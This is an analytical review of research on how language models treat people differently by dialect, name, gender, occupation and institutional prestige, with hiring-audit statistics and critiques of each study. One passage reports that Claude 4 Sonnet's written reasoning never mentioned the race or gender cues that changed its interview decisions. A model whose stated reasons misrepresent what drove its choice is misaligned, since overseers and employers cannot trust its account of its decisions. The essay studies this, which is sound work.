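Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about the writers of short self-introductions. Each of the 15 introductions had two versions with the same content, one in standard English and one in African American English. The table shows how much less often the models answered yes when the introduction was in African American English.

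| Judgement | Average gap in percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is by an educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Writer is hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Writer is intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Writer is self-disciplined | −14.8 | 16 of 19 |

The gap in professional tone is partly a matter of definition, because many people use "professional" to mean writing in the standard dialect, but the gap in hireability is harder to excuse, since the two versions described the same person with the same background. Most models also rated the writer as less intelligent, which an employer could not explain by arguing that informal language in an introduction shows poor judgement about the occasion. Ordinary writing might be penalised less than these texts were, because Törnberg added the dialect's features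 systematically, and Hofmann and colleagues found that more such features in a text produce stronger stereotypes.

Names had the opposite effect. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with White names in otherwise identical biographies, by an average of 3.1 points for Black names and 7.6 for Arab names. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected for names, which are easy to audit, and have overlooked dialect. If so, an employer who tests a model only by swapping names could conclude that it slightly favours Black applicants, then use it to read cover letters, where it rates them lower because of dialect.

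#### Prestige or race

African American English has low prestige, but it also identifies a racial group, so a penalty for using it could come from either. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) helps to separate the two by including two varieties of English from Nigeria. Ten models associated both African American English and a Nigerian vernacular with more negative housing-related adjectives, such as those a landlord might use to describe a tenant. The models did not do this with Nigeria's standard English, which has high prestige there, and in some contexts the pattern reversed. Prestige can explain the difference between the two Nigerian varieties, but nationality and race cannot, because their speakers share both. Another possible explanation is that the standard variety looks more like the edited text that makes up much of a model's training data.

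Models can also show more bias when they compare people than when they judge each person alone. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The gap in ratings between dialects was larger when the models saw both versions of a tweet together than when they saw one at a time. Similarly, in the experiment with requests for journal articles, models treated all countries alike until they had to choose between two people. A company that asks a model to rank applicants against each other may therefore get more bias than one that has the model score each applicant alone.

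Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialects in the prompt made the gap larger. This counts somewhat against the idea that models are prejudiced only when nobody mentions the group, though a label for a dialect is not quite the same as a label for a race. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the extra bias from side-by-side comparison when the dialects had no labels. Training a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score reduced the gap for several traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to comparisons.

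### The user's own occupation

A model can also respond to the status of the person it is talking to. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked models for help with illegal acts and varied the user's stated occupation. They paired 2,842 requests based on Chinese court cases with 44 occupations, and 2,905 based on American cases with 48. In both sets of cases, GPT-4o was more likely to help when the user's occupation had lower prestige. The same was true of DeepSeek-R1 in the Chinese cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in the American ones.

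The effect is real but very small. In the researchers' logistic regressions, each extra point of prestige raised the log-odds of a safe answer by 0.001 to 0.003. At 0.002 per point, a difference of 50 points on a 100-point scale multiplies the odds by e<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.11. A model that gives safe answers to 57 percent of requests from users in a low-prestige job would give them to about 59 percent of requests from users whose job scores 50 points higher. Detecting a difference this small takes many thousands of answers, and the researchers collected more than 100,000 per model.

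People with less prestigious jobs got more of what they asked for, whereas simple deference to status would favour people with more prestigious jobs. Wang and colleagues regard this as a disadvantage for those users because it exposes them to more legal risk. Occupations also differ in ways other than prestige. A model might be stricter with a lawyer than with a labourer because a lawyer should know better, in which case it would be responding to what the job involves rather than to its prestige.

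### Deference between models

The most direct test of status as sociologists understand it is whether one party defers to another. Barkett adapted Berger's experiment, the classic test of expectation states theory, to pairs of language models. Two models independently rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. Each then learned about its partner, saw the partner's rating, and could revise its own. In the prompt, Barkett told them that taking the partner's judgement into account was legitimate and valuable. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

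Each pair consisted of GPT-4.1-nano and either a second GPT-4.1-nano or the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Each combination of models and labels had about 500 trials. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model deferred.

| Pair | Labels | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical models | First senior, second junior | 24.1 | 59.2 |
| Identical models | Equal | 42.5 | 44.1 |
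| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8 | 75.4 |

Barkett concludes that labels create a hierarchy between models of equal ability, and that differences in ability override the labels. The first conclusion is well supported as a description of behaviour, because the model labelled junior deferred 35 percentage points more often than an identical model labelled senior.

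#### Did the weaker model recognise a stronger one?

The evidence for the second conclusion comes from trials with equal labels. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to GPT-4.1-nano in 77.9 percent of trials, whereas GPT-4.1-nano deferred to another copy of itself in 44.1 percent. Barkett infers that the weaker model deferred because it had some implicit sense of its partner's greater ability. But the two rates come from different models, so the gap may partly reflect how readily each model revises its ratings.

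The mixed pairs without labels are a better test of whether ability determined who deferred. If it did, GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model, should have deferred much more often than GPT-4.1-nano, but the two deferred almost equally often, at 75.4 and 75.8 percent. GPT-4.1-nano also deferred far more often to GPT-3.5-turbo than to a copy of itself. The introductions did not name the partner's model, so the only direct evidence of its ability was a single number.

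A simpler explanation fits these figures better. A model can move towards its partner's rating only if the two ratings differ, and two copies of the same model will probably agree more often than two different models. Suppose every model defers in 80 percent of the trials where it disagrees with its partner. If identical models disagree in 55 percent of trials, they will defer in 44 percent of all trials. If different models disagree in 95 percent, they will defer in 76 percent. These disagreement rates are hypothetical, but they reproduce the observed pattern without any difference in status or perceived ability. Counting deference only in trials where the ratings differed would test this explanation.

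It cannot account for the effect of the senior and junior labels. Both models in a pair face the same disagreements, so a gap of 35 points between them must come from something else. GPT-3.5-turbo, by contrast, hardly responded to its labels, deferring in 74 to 78 percent of trials whatever they were. This alone could explain why making it the senior partner did not reverse the hierarchy, even if neither model knew which was more capable.

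#### Obeying an instruction or inferring competence

The labels indicated whose judgement should prevail as well as who had higher status. The senior model was told that it was the team leader and that its assessments carried the most weight, and the junior model was told to give its partner's judgement significant weight. A model that follows instructions will defer more after reading this, even if it has never learned that senior people tend to be right. In an earlier pilot, Barkett described the partners' credentials and expertise without saying whose judgement should prevail. The difference in deference was only 6 percentage points and not statistically significant.

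Barkett accepts that the models seem to have responded more to instructions about roles than to social signals. This makes the experiment a poor match for Berger's. In the original study, the researchers falsely told each airman that his partner held a different rank, and left him to work out whether rank had anything to do with judging black and white rectangles. The models had credentials that were relevant to the task, which should have made deference easier to produce, but they showed little of it until the prompt stated who should prevail. The pilot does not rule out a small effect of credentials, and larger models might be more sensitive to them than GPT-4.1-nano.

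A better test would give one partner an impressive title unrelated to film reviews and say nothing about whose opinion counts. The result would matter to anyone who uses several models together or uses one to weigh several people's opinions. They can remove an instruction to defer by editing the prompt, but a model that infers competence from titles may keep doing so as long as the titles are visible.

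## What résumé audits find when only the applicant's identity changes

Economists test for hiring discrimination with correspondence audits. They send employers equally good applications that differ in one signal, usually a name that suggests the applicant's race or gender. They assign the names at random, so if one group of names gets more replies on average, the names must be the cause. Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model by asking it to screen the applications, then compare its choices with those of real employers.

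American employers favour White-sounding names on average, but most recent models do not. When the models' yes-or-no decisions differ by race or gender, they usually favour Black and female names, although some models also estimate lower salaries for women.

### The human baseline

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth records to pick first names that were much more common among white people than Black people, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Jerome, which many people did not recognise as distinctively Black.

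Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. A White name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. Better credentials raised callbacks by nearly 30 percent for White names but by less for Black names, so the gap was wider among applicants with better credentials.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Each job received up to four pairs of applications, with one White and one Black name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with White names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

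Later papers give this gap as either 2.1 or 1.6 points. The published article reports an average of 2.1, or 2.05 before rounding in a regression with controls. It also reports 1.6 for narrower quantities, such as the gap in the experiment's first wave for a reference group of men under 40 with no associate degree or club membership. The right figure to compare with a model's average gap is 2.1.

Discrimination varied greatly between companies. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

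### Fourteen models as recruiters

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this experiment to 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model was given one profile at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview.

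Only pairs in which the two profiles got different answers affect the gap. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, there were 1,396 such pairs. The White-coded name alone got a yes in 953 of them and the Black-coded name alone in 443, so the callback gap was:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If the names made no difference, each side should have won about half of the 1,396 pairs. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

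(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The table gives the gaps for all 14 models in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White-coded or male names, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black-coded or female names. An asterisk marks a gap that remains significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

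| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12\* | +1.92\* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | −0.53\* |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.68\* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80\* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | No result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61\* | −1.85\* |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67\* | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70\* | −0.41\* |
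| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04\* | −2.12\* |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04\* | −0.63\* |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60\* | −0.67\* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01\* | −0.84\* |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-coded names, and the only one that clearly favoured men.

#### How the gap compares with employers'

Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger than the gap among employers, which they put at 1.6 points. The published figure for employers is 2.1 points, which is the same size as GPT-3.5-turbo's gap.

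Even that match depends on how the gap is measured. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 percent of all profiles, whereas employers contacted 24 percent of applicants, so in relative terms a White name brought about 2 percent more callbacks from the model and 9 percent more from employers. The model's gap is the larger one when rejections are compared instead. It rejected Black-coded names about a quarter more often than White-coded ones, while employers failed to contact them about 3 percent more often.

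#### One old model and thirteen newer ones

Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that developers' post-training first overcorrected a bias learned from text and then became more neutral. Their evidence that later models do not favour White names is strong because it covers 13 models from eight developers, but their evidence about the earlier generation comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo. They cite a 2023 study by Veldanda and co-authors that found no detectable racial or gender bias in a small number of models from that period, though its résumés were less closely matched. Gao and colleagues did not compare any model before and after post-training, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

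They also report that models that favour Black-coded names tend to favour women, as if a single mechanism shifted both preferences. That pattern also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, but close to zero when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest preference for Black-coded names but only a modest one for women, and Claude 3 Haiku has the largest preference for women but no detectable racial gap.

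#### A small gap can hide many changed decisions

GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap on average, yet it gave different answers to the two profiles in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12 percent of the total. It favored the White-coded name in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black-coded name in 1,421, so the differences nearly cancel out in the average. In each of these pairs, changing the name would change whether the applicant got an interview.

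The same model also advanced 13 percent of profiles in the race comparison and 45 percent in the gender comparison. The prompt and the kind of profile were the same, so nothing in the design explains the 32-point difference. This is a reason for caution about gaps of less than one point.

Several of the newer models tested are smaller, cheaper models that developers sell alongside their best ones, and Gao and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. No published audit of this kind appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026.

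### Higher salary estimates for men

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a salary instead of choosing whom to interview. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title (such as Mr. or Mrs.), pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive wording. For example, Mrs. Emily Walker was "understanding" and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen was "technical" and a "technical lead".

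Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher average pay estimates. The differences ranged from 0.98 to 2.82 percent, and from $756 to $2,715 a year.

#### Separating the name from the wording

The male and female versions had different descriptions as well as different names. To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and also paired male names with the female wording and female names with the male wording. With all four combinations, the effect of the name line (name, title and pronouns) and the effect of the wording add up to the whole gap. For DeepSeek as an ordinary recruiter:

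1.47 percent (name line) + 1.03 percent (wording) = 2.50 percent

The name line therefore accounts for 59 percent of that gap. The table shows the percentage by which a male name line or male-coded wording raises the estimate, and asterisks mark statistically significant effects. The table omits GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had retired it by then.

| Model | Recruiter: name line | Recruiter: wording | HR expert: name line | HR expert: wording |
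| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 | 1.03\* | −0.19 | 1.49\* |
| DeepSeek | 1.47\* | 1.03\* | 0.45 | 1.51\* |
| Llama | 1.33\* | 2.34\* | 1.99\* | 1.68\* |
| Mistral | 1.19\* | 2.48\* | 0.47 | 2.85\* |

The wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, and the name line raised it in four. The wording's effect is hard to interpret as gender bias because the male descriptions included phrases such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair". An employer would expect to pay a board committee chair more than someone described only as a people manager, whatever their gender. The name line is better evidence about gender itself, and it made no detectable difference for GPT-4o-mini.

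Giving the models the role of a fairness-trained expert did not reliably narrow the salary gap. When the models considered the whole profile, the role significantly changed the gap only for GPT-3.5, narrowing it by $321. Telling the models to base the salary on the name alone, though they still saw the full profile, widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations. Few employers would give that instruction, so this result shows how sensitive the models can be to names rather than how they would normally behave.

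Differences by race were less consistent and did not follow the usual American status order. Asian versions tended to receive the highest estimates, and White and Native American versions the lowest. The models often could not identify the intended group for White and Native American versions, and they identified White versions as White only 8 percent of the time. The White versions therefore work more like résumés with no racial signal than like résumés from a recognised high-status group.

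#### An estimate is not an offer

Keita and colleagues note that women still earn less than men in comparable jobs. A model that estimates a lower salary for a woman may therefore be predicting what employers pay, rather than recommending what this applicant should get. That reading is natural because the requests named no employer, vacancy or budget. A callback decision, by contrast, determines whether the applicant advances.

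The two experiments may seem to disagree because one measured callbacks and the other measured salary estimates. In the callback audit, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.1 8B favoured women. In the salary experiment, a DeepSeek model and a small Llama model gave men higher estimates even when the wording was the same, though the versions may differ between the experiments. A model could advance more women and still predict lower salaries for them without contradiction. This explanation isn't needed for GPT-4o-mini, whose salary gap seems to come from the wording. Keita and colleagues also point to the difference in outputs, but they did not test whether it explains the results.

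A prediction that an applicant earns less can still do harm if an employer uses it to set pay. The lower salary then becomes part of the evidence for the next prediction, much as the status beliefs Ridgeway studies help create the differences they seem to describe. Asking a model separately what an applicant probably earns and what the employer should offer would show whether its recommendation repeats the market's pay gap.

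### Names in summaries and recommendations

Employers may also use a model to summarise applications for a person or another model to judge. Keita and colleagues asked models for short recommendations and found that they used more words for warmth when describing women and more words for assertiveness when describing men. Most of this difference came from the models repeating words already in the profiles. When the researchers removed those words from both versions, the differences shrank sharply, although DeepSeek, in the role of an ordinary recruiter, kept about 70 percent of its difference in warmth.

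Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, changed only the applicant's name. They collected nearly a million summaries from four models, using eight groups of names that combined four races or ethnicities with two genders. Each summary had three factual sentences about the applicant's experience and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for the job. They instructed the models to leave out sensitive attributes and refer to everyone as "they".

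On average, changing the name altered the length by less than one word and barely affected how positive or negative the tone was. The facts also stayed largely the same. Names mattered mainly in the fourth sentence, and mainly in a minority of cases. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" when the name suggested an Asian woman, but of "staff management" when it suggested a Black man. An automatic classifier scored how strongly each sentence presented the applicant as someone who takes charge, giving the first 0.08 and the second 0.90. Many recruiters might not notice the difference, so it may matter less than the scores suggest.

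#### Could the wording change a decision?

To find out, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models saw the résumé, the full summary, or only its fourth sentence. With a pass mark of 6, if k of an applicant's eight names pass, the share of pairs of names that get different results is:

k(8 − k) / 28

For example, if six names pass and two fail, the share is 12/28, or 43 percent. The table gives the average share over all applicants, using summaries written by a Gemma model.

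| What the judging model saw | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Résumé | 5.6 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8 percent | 10.2 percent |
| Full summary | 4.4 percent | 4.4 percent |

Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the judges saw the résumé itself. When the judges saw only the fourth sentence, these consistent differences disappeared or became negligible, but individual scores varied more, which an audit comparing only group averages would have missed.

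The risk is smaller when the judge has the full summary, as most employers probably would. GPT-4o-mini changed its decision less often with a full summary than with the résumé, but the fourth sentence still had some influence. Among applicants whose fourth sentence varied most, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points in 15.2 percent of cases when the judge read full summaries and in 7.2 percent when it read the résumé.

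#### Telling a name effect from noise

Models can give different answers to the same request, so some of this variation would occur without any change of name. Nghiem and colleagues checked for this by running each request twice. Of the cases in which a new name changed the assessment sharply, 72 to 88 percent also changed sharply when the name stayed the same. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 20 percent. Changing the name therefore mostly affects assessments that are already unstable. As a cheap safeguard, employers can run every application twice and send those with unstable assessments to a person, without needing to know anyone's race.

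Comparing several groups at once can also make noise look like bias. Suppose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point and names have no effect. Two scores will differ by 1.1 points on average, but the highest and lowest of eight will differ by 2.8. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether models that take actions discriminate, warns that researchers must correct for this. Its own ranking of groups rests on effects of only 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of the random variation between calls. A simple comparison needs about 400 answers per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

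### Realistic prompts and larger gaps

Karvonen and Marks (2025) report the largest gaps in interview decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés for IT jobs, varied whether the names suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked whether to interview each one. Every prompt included an instruction against bias, and they averaged the results over four versions of that instruction.

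These instructions seemed to work in a simple prompt, where the four open models tested had racial gaps of less than about 2 points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

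Small changes to the task made these gaps disappear and return. The racial gap vanished when the three commercial models had to reason briefly before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer who tested one version of the prompt could easily reach the wrong conclusion about another.

Phrases from Meta's careers page about wanting people from all backgrounds might have encouraged the models to favour under-represented groups. Karvonen and Marks removed all of these phrases from the prompt, and the gaps stayed about the same size. However, the instructions against discrimination remained and may have contributed to the gaps. Gao and colleagues gave no such instruction and found much smaller gaps in the same direction, but the two experiments also differ in models, résumés and other details.

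Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name suggested a different race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, and gave ordinary professional reasons for both the original and the changed decision.

#### Removing the signal inside the model

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations. Unlike Fuentes and Mueller's steering, which pushed a model one way or the other, this method gives every applicant the same neutral value for race and gender, in three steps:

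1. Find a direction, u, for race by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's, as Fuentes and Mueller did for expertise, then rescale the result and shorten it to length 1.
2. Measure how far each group's average extends in that direction, and take the midpoint, b.
3. While the model processes an application, move its activations, v, to the midpoint:

v<sub>new</sub> = v − (v · u − b)u

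Suppose an applicant's activations were only two numbers, v = (10, 5), with u = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 7. Then v · u is 10, which is 3 above the midpoint. Subtracting 3u gives (8.2, 2.6), whose dot product with u is 7. After the same adjustment, every other applicant's activations would also have a dot product of 7 with u, so the model could no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers made this change in every layer of the model and at every word or word fragment.

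The method reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios rather than from the résumés. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models, by 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

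This method requires the ability to change a model's activations, which most customers of commercial models lack. Karvonen and Marks tested it on two races and two genders, and an employer would need more directions to cover other groups. Still, its success supports the view that developers can correct a decision without erasing everything a model knows. The researchers were trying to remove only the influence of race and gender on the choice of whom to interview, not associations such as the one between nurses and caregiving.

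### Why audits disagree

Older results are mixed. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models that match résumés to job descriptions. The models often ranked White-associated names above Black-associated ones and favoured female-associated names in only 11.1 percent of cases. Their study is still an important reason for caution about that kind of search tool, but it provides little evidence of how a current chatbot answers a recruiter's question. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jiafu An and co-authors in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés, giving higher scores to women and lower ones to Black men.

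*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most striking comparison afterwards. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them had about as much effect as changing the names.

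*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that results also depend on how identity is signalled. The clearest example is Törnberg's experiment, in which models slightly favoured Black names but rated people who wrote in African American English as much less hireable. Removing names from applications would not hide signals like dialect. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on résumés with membership of a university's alumni group, models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

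In yes-or-no interview decisions by recent chat models, both large experiments found either no gap or a gap in favour of Black and female applicants. Most of the conflicting results come from older models, other kinds of tools, or outputs other than yes-or-no decisions. But the size of the gap changes so much with the prompt that no single number describes how biased a model is.

### Is a name effect a status effect?

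A name can suggest social class as well as race. If employers avoided names like Lakisha because they sounded poor, Black names more common in educated families should get more callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks with the education of mothers who had chosen each name and found little relationship. An address in a wealthier neighbourhood helped applicants in general, but it helped those with Black names no more than those with White names.

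The larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Kline and colleagues found no detectable differences in callbacks between first names of the same race and sex. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), a later analysis of the experiment, estimates that race and sex explain nearly all of the variation in callbacks across its 76 first names. Employers therefore seem to respond to the race a name suggests rather than to family background.

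A résumé audit measures how employers treat applicants, but it cannot by itself establish why. Employers might assume that White applicants are more competent, since race can itself be a status characteristic. They might also dislike Black applicants, or expect their customers to. Kline and colleagues found larger racial gaps in jobs that involve dealing with customers, which fits the last explanation, although the pattern was weak within individual companies.

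GPT-3.5-turbo's preferences for White and male names match the usual American status order. The newer models' preferences run against that order, so these models cannot simply be acting on it. Post-training may have taught them to compensate groups that face discrimination, much as large models gave journal articles to people from poorer countries. To do this, a model would have to recognise which names belong to those groups. Karvonen and Marks's method works, which confirms that models encode race and gender, but it does not show that they encode how those groups rank.

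Finding no penalty for Black names is weak evidence that status has no effect on a model's decisions, because developers may have corrected for names in particular, as Törnberg suggested. A better test of status would keep the name the same and change a sign of prestige that is only weakly related to race or gender.

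## Do schools, journals and countries on a résumé change its score?

Universities and journals signal status more openly than names do, and models respond to both. Candidates from a world-famous university score slightly higher than otherwise identical candidates from an obscure one, and the journal that published a candidate's paper can make a much bigger difference. The evidence on countries is harder to interpret because most experiments change something else along with the country.

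### MIT against three other universities

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) ran the most direct test in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*. Four small or older models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) scored candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios about scholarships, research jobs, business loans, health research grants and development proposals. The candidates' credentials stayed the same while their names, universities or journals changed. Each of the three experiments combined 12 profiles with the 30 scenarios and four models, for 1,440 calls per experiment and 4,320 in total.

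One experiment compared universities from different bands of the QS world ranking.

| University | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| MIT | 7.761 |
| University of Chile | 7.572 |
| National University of Colombia | 7.583 |
| University of Guayaquil, Ecuador | 7.464 |

Résumés listing MIT scored 0.297 points higher than those listing Guayaquil, which QS does not rank (95 percent confidence interval, 0.175 to 0.422). The gap between MIT and the University of Chile makes up nearly two thirds of that difference. Scores did not differ significantly among candidates with English, Latino and Arabic names, though those with English names scored lowest.

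MIT and Guayaquil differ in country as well as prestige, so the next experiment crossed the two.

| | United States | Latin America |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More prestigious | MIT: 7.758 | UNAM, Mexico: 7.525 |
| Less prestigious | Framingham State: 7.467 | Guayaquil: 7.447 |

The prestige effect is the difference between the averages of the two rows, and the country effect is the difference between the averages of the two columns:

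(7.758 + 7.525)/2 − (7.467 + 7.447)/2 ≈ 0.185

(7.758 + 7.467)/2 − (7.525 + 7.447)/2 ≈ 0.126

Both effects are statistically significant, but the data do not establish Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's conclusion that prestige matters 1.5 times as much as country. If you subtract the country effect from the prestige effect, the scores for MIT and Guayaquil cancel out, leaving UNAM's score minus Framingham State's. That difference is 0.058 points, with a confidence interval from −0.072 to 0.186, so chance could easily explain it. In the hiring scenarios alone, the country effect (0.187) was slightly larger than the prestige effect (0.160).

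The results can be described more simply as a bonus for MIT. The other three universities scored within 0.08 points of one another, even though UNAM ranks far above Framingham State and Guayaquil. Four universities are too few to tell whether the models were responding to prestige in general or to a handful of very famous names.

The country effect is also the opposite of what AlDahoul and colleagues found in their experiment, where large models preferred requesters from poorer countries. This is perhaps because scoring a candidate means judging merit rather than need.

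### *Nature* against a peripheral journal

The remaining experiment changed the journal where the candidate had published, which was either *Nature* or *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning* (NCML), a little-known open-access journal.

| | MIT | Guayaquil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Nature* | 7.971 | 7.822 |
| NCML | 6.225 | 5.694 |

On average, publishing in *Nature* rather than NCML added 1.937 points to a candidate's score, while being from MIT rather than Guayaquil added 0.341. A candidate from Guayaquil with a paper in *Nature* therefore outscored one from MIT with a paper in NCML by about 1.6 points. The journal effect ranged from 0.88 points for Llama to 2.94 for Claude.

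A publication in *Nature* raised the Guayaquil candidate's score by 2.13 points and the MIT candidate's by 1.75. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache call this a "rescue effect" but accept that MIT candidates may have had less room to improve.

The experiment did not include a candidate with no named journal, so it can't be used to separate a bonus for *Nature* from a penalty for NCML. In the university experiment, MIT candidates scored 7.76, much closer to their score with *Nature* (7.97) than with NCML (6.23). If the scenarios were otherwise comparable, this suggests that most of the journal effect was a penalty for NCML.

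Whether this is bias depends on the decision. *Nature* rejects most of the papers it receives, so a paper there is evidence that the work passed a demanding selection process. A research employer has good reason to consider that, much more than a bank deciding on a business loan does. NCML is also an odd choice to represent ordinary low-prestige journals, because its title names an unusual field, neutrosophic logic, which Smarandache founded. A model could give the candidate a lower score because of the field rather than the journal's standing.

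Leyva-Vázquez is NCML's editor-in-chief, and Smarandache edits another journal in the same field. NCML published an earlier version of the two university experiments, though a co-editor handled the editorial decision. The researchers point out that the result reflects badly on NCML, which makes a promotional motive unlikely. I would put more weight on a replication by other researchers that included more universities, mid-ranking journals and stronger models.

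### Why 0.3 points can matter

A gap of 0.3 points out of 10 can matter a great deal when only the highest scorers advance. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, and MIT candidates average 0.3 points more than equally good candidates from Guayaquil. A cut-off that admits 10 percent of the Guayaquil candidates would then admit about 20 percent of the MIT candidates.

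1. On a bell curve, the top 10 percent starts 1.28 standard deviations above the average.
2. The MIT advantage is 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43 standard deviations.
3. For MIT candidates, the cut-off is therefore only 1.28 − 0.43 = 0.85 standard deviations above their average.
4. About 20 percent of a bell curve lies above that point.

MIT candidates pass the cut-off at twice the rate. That ratio depends on how strict the cut-off is and how widely the scores vary.

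| Standard deviation | Guayaquil candidates admitted | MIT candidates admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 0.7 | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| 0.7 | 1 percent | 3 percent |
| 2.0 | 10 percent | 13 percent |

The last row may be closer to a real applicant pool. In the experiments, the standard deviation of scores for a given model and profile was roughly 0.4 to 0.9, but those candidates all had the same credentials. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, so their scores are more spread out and a fixed bonus matters less. The bonus would then mostly affect choices between candidates whose scores were already close.

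### Schools in other hiring tests

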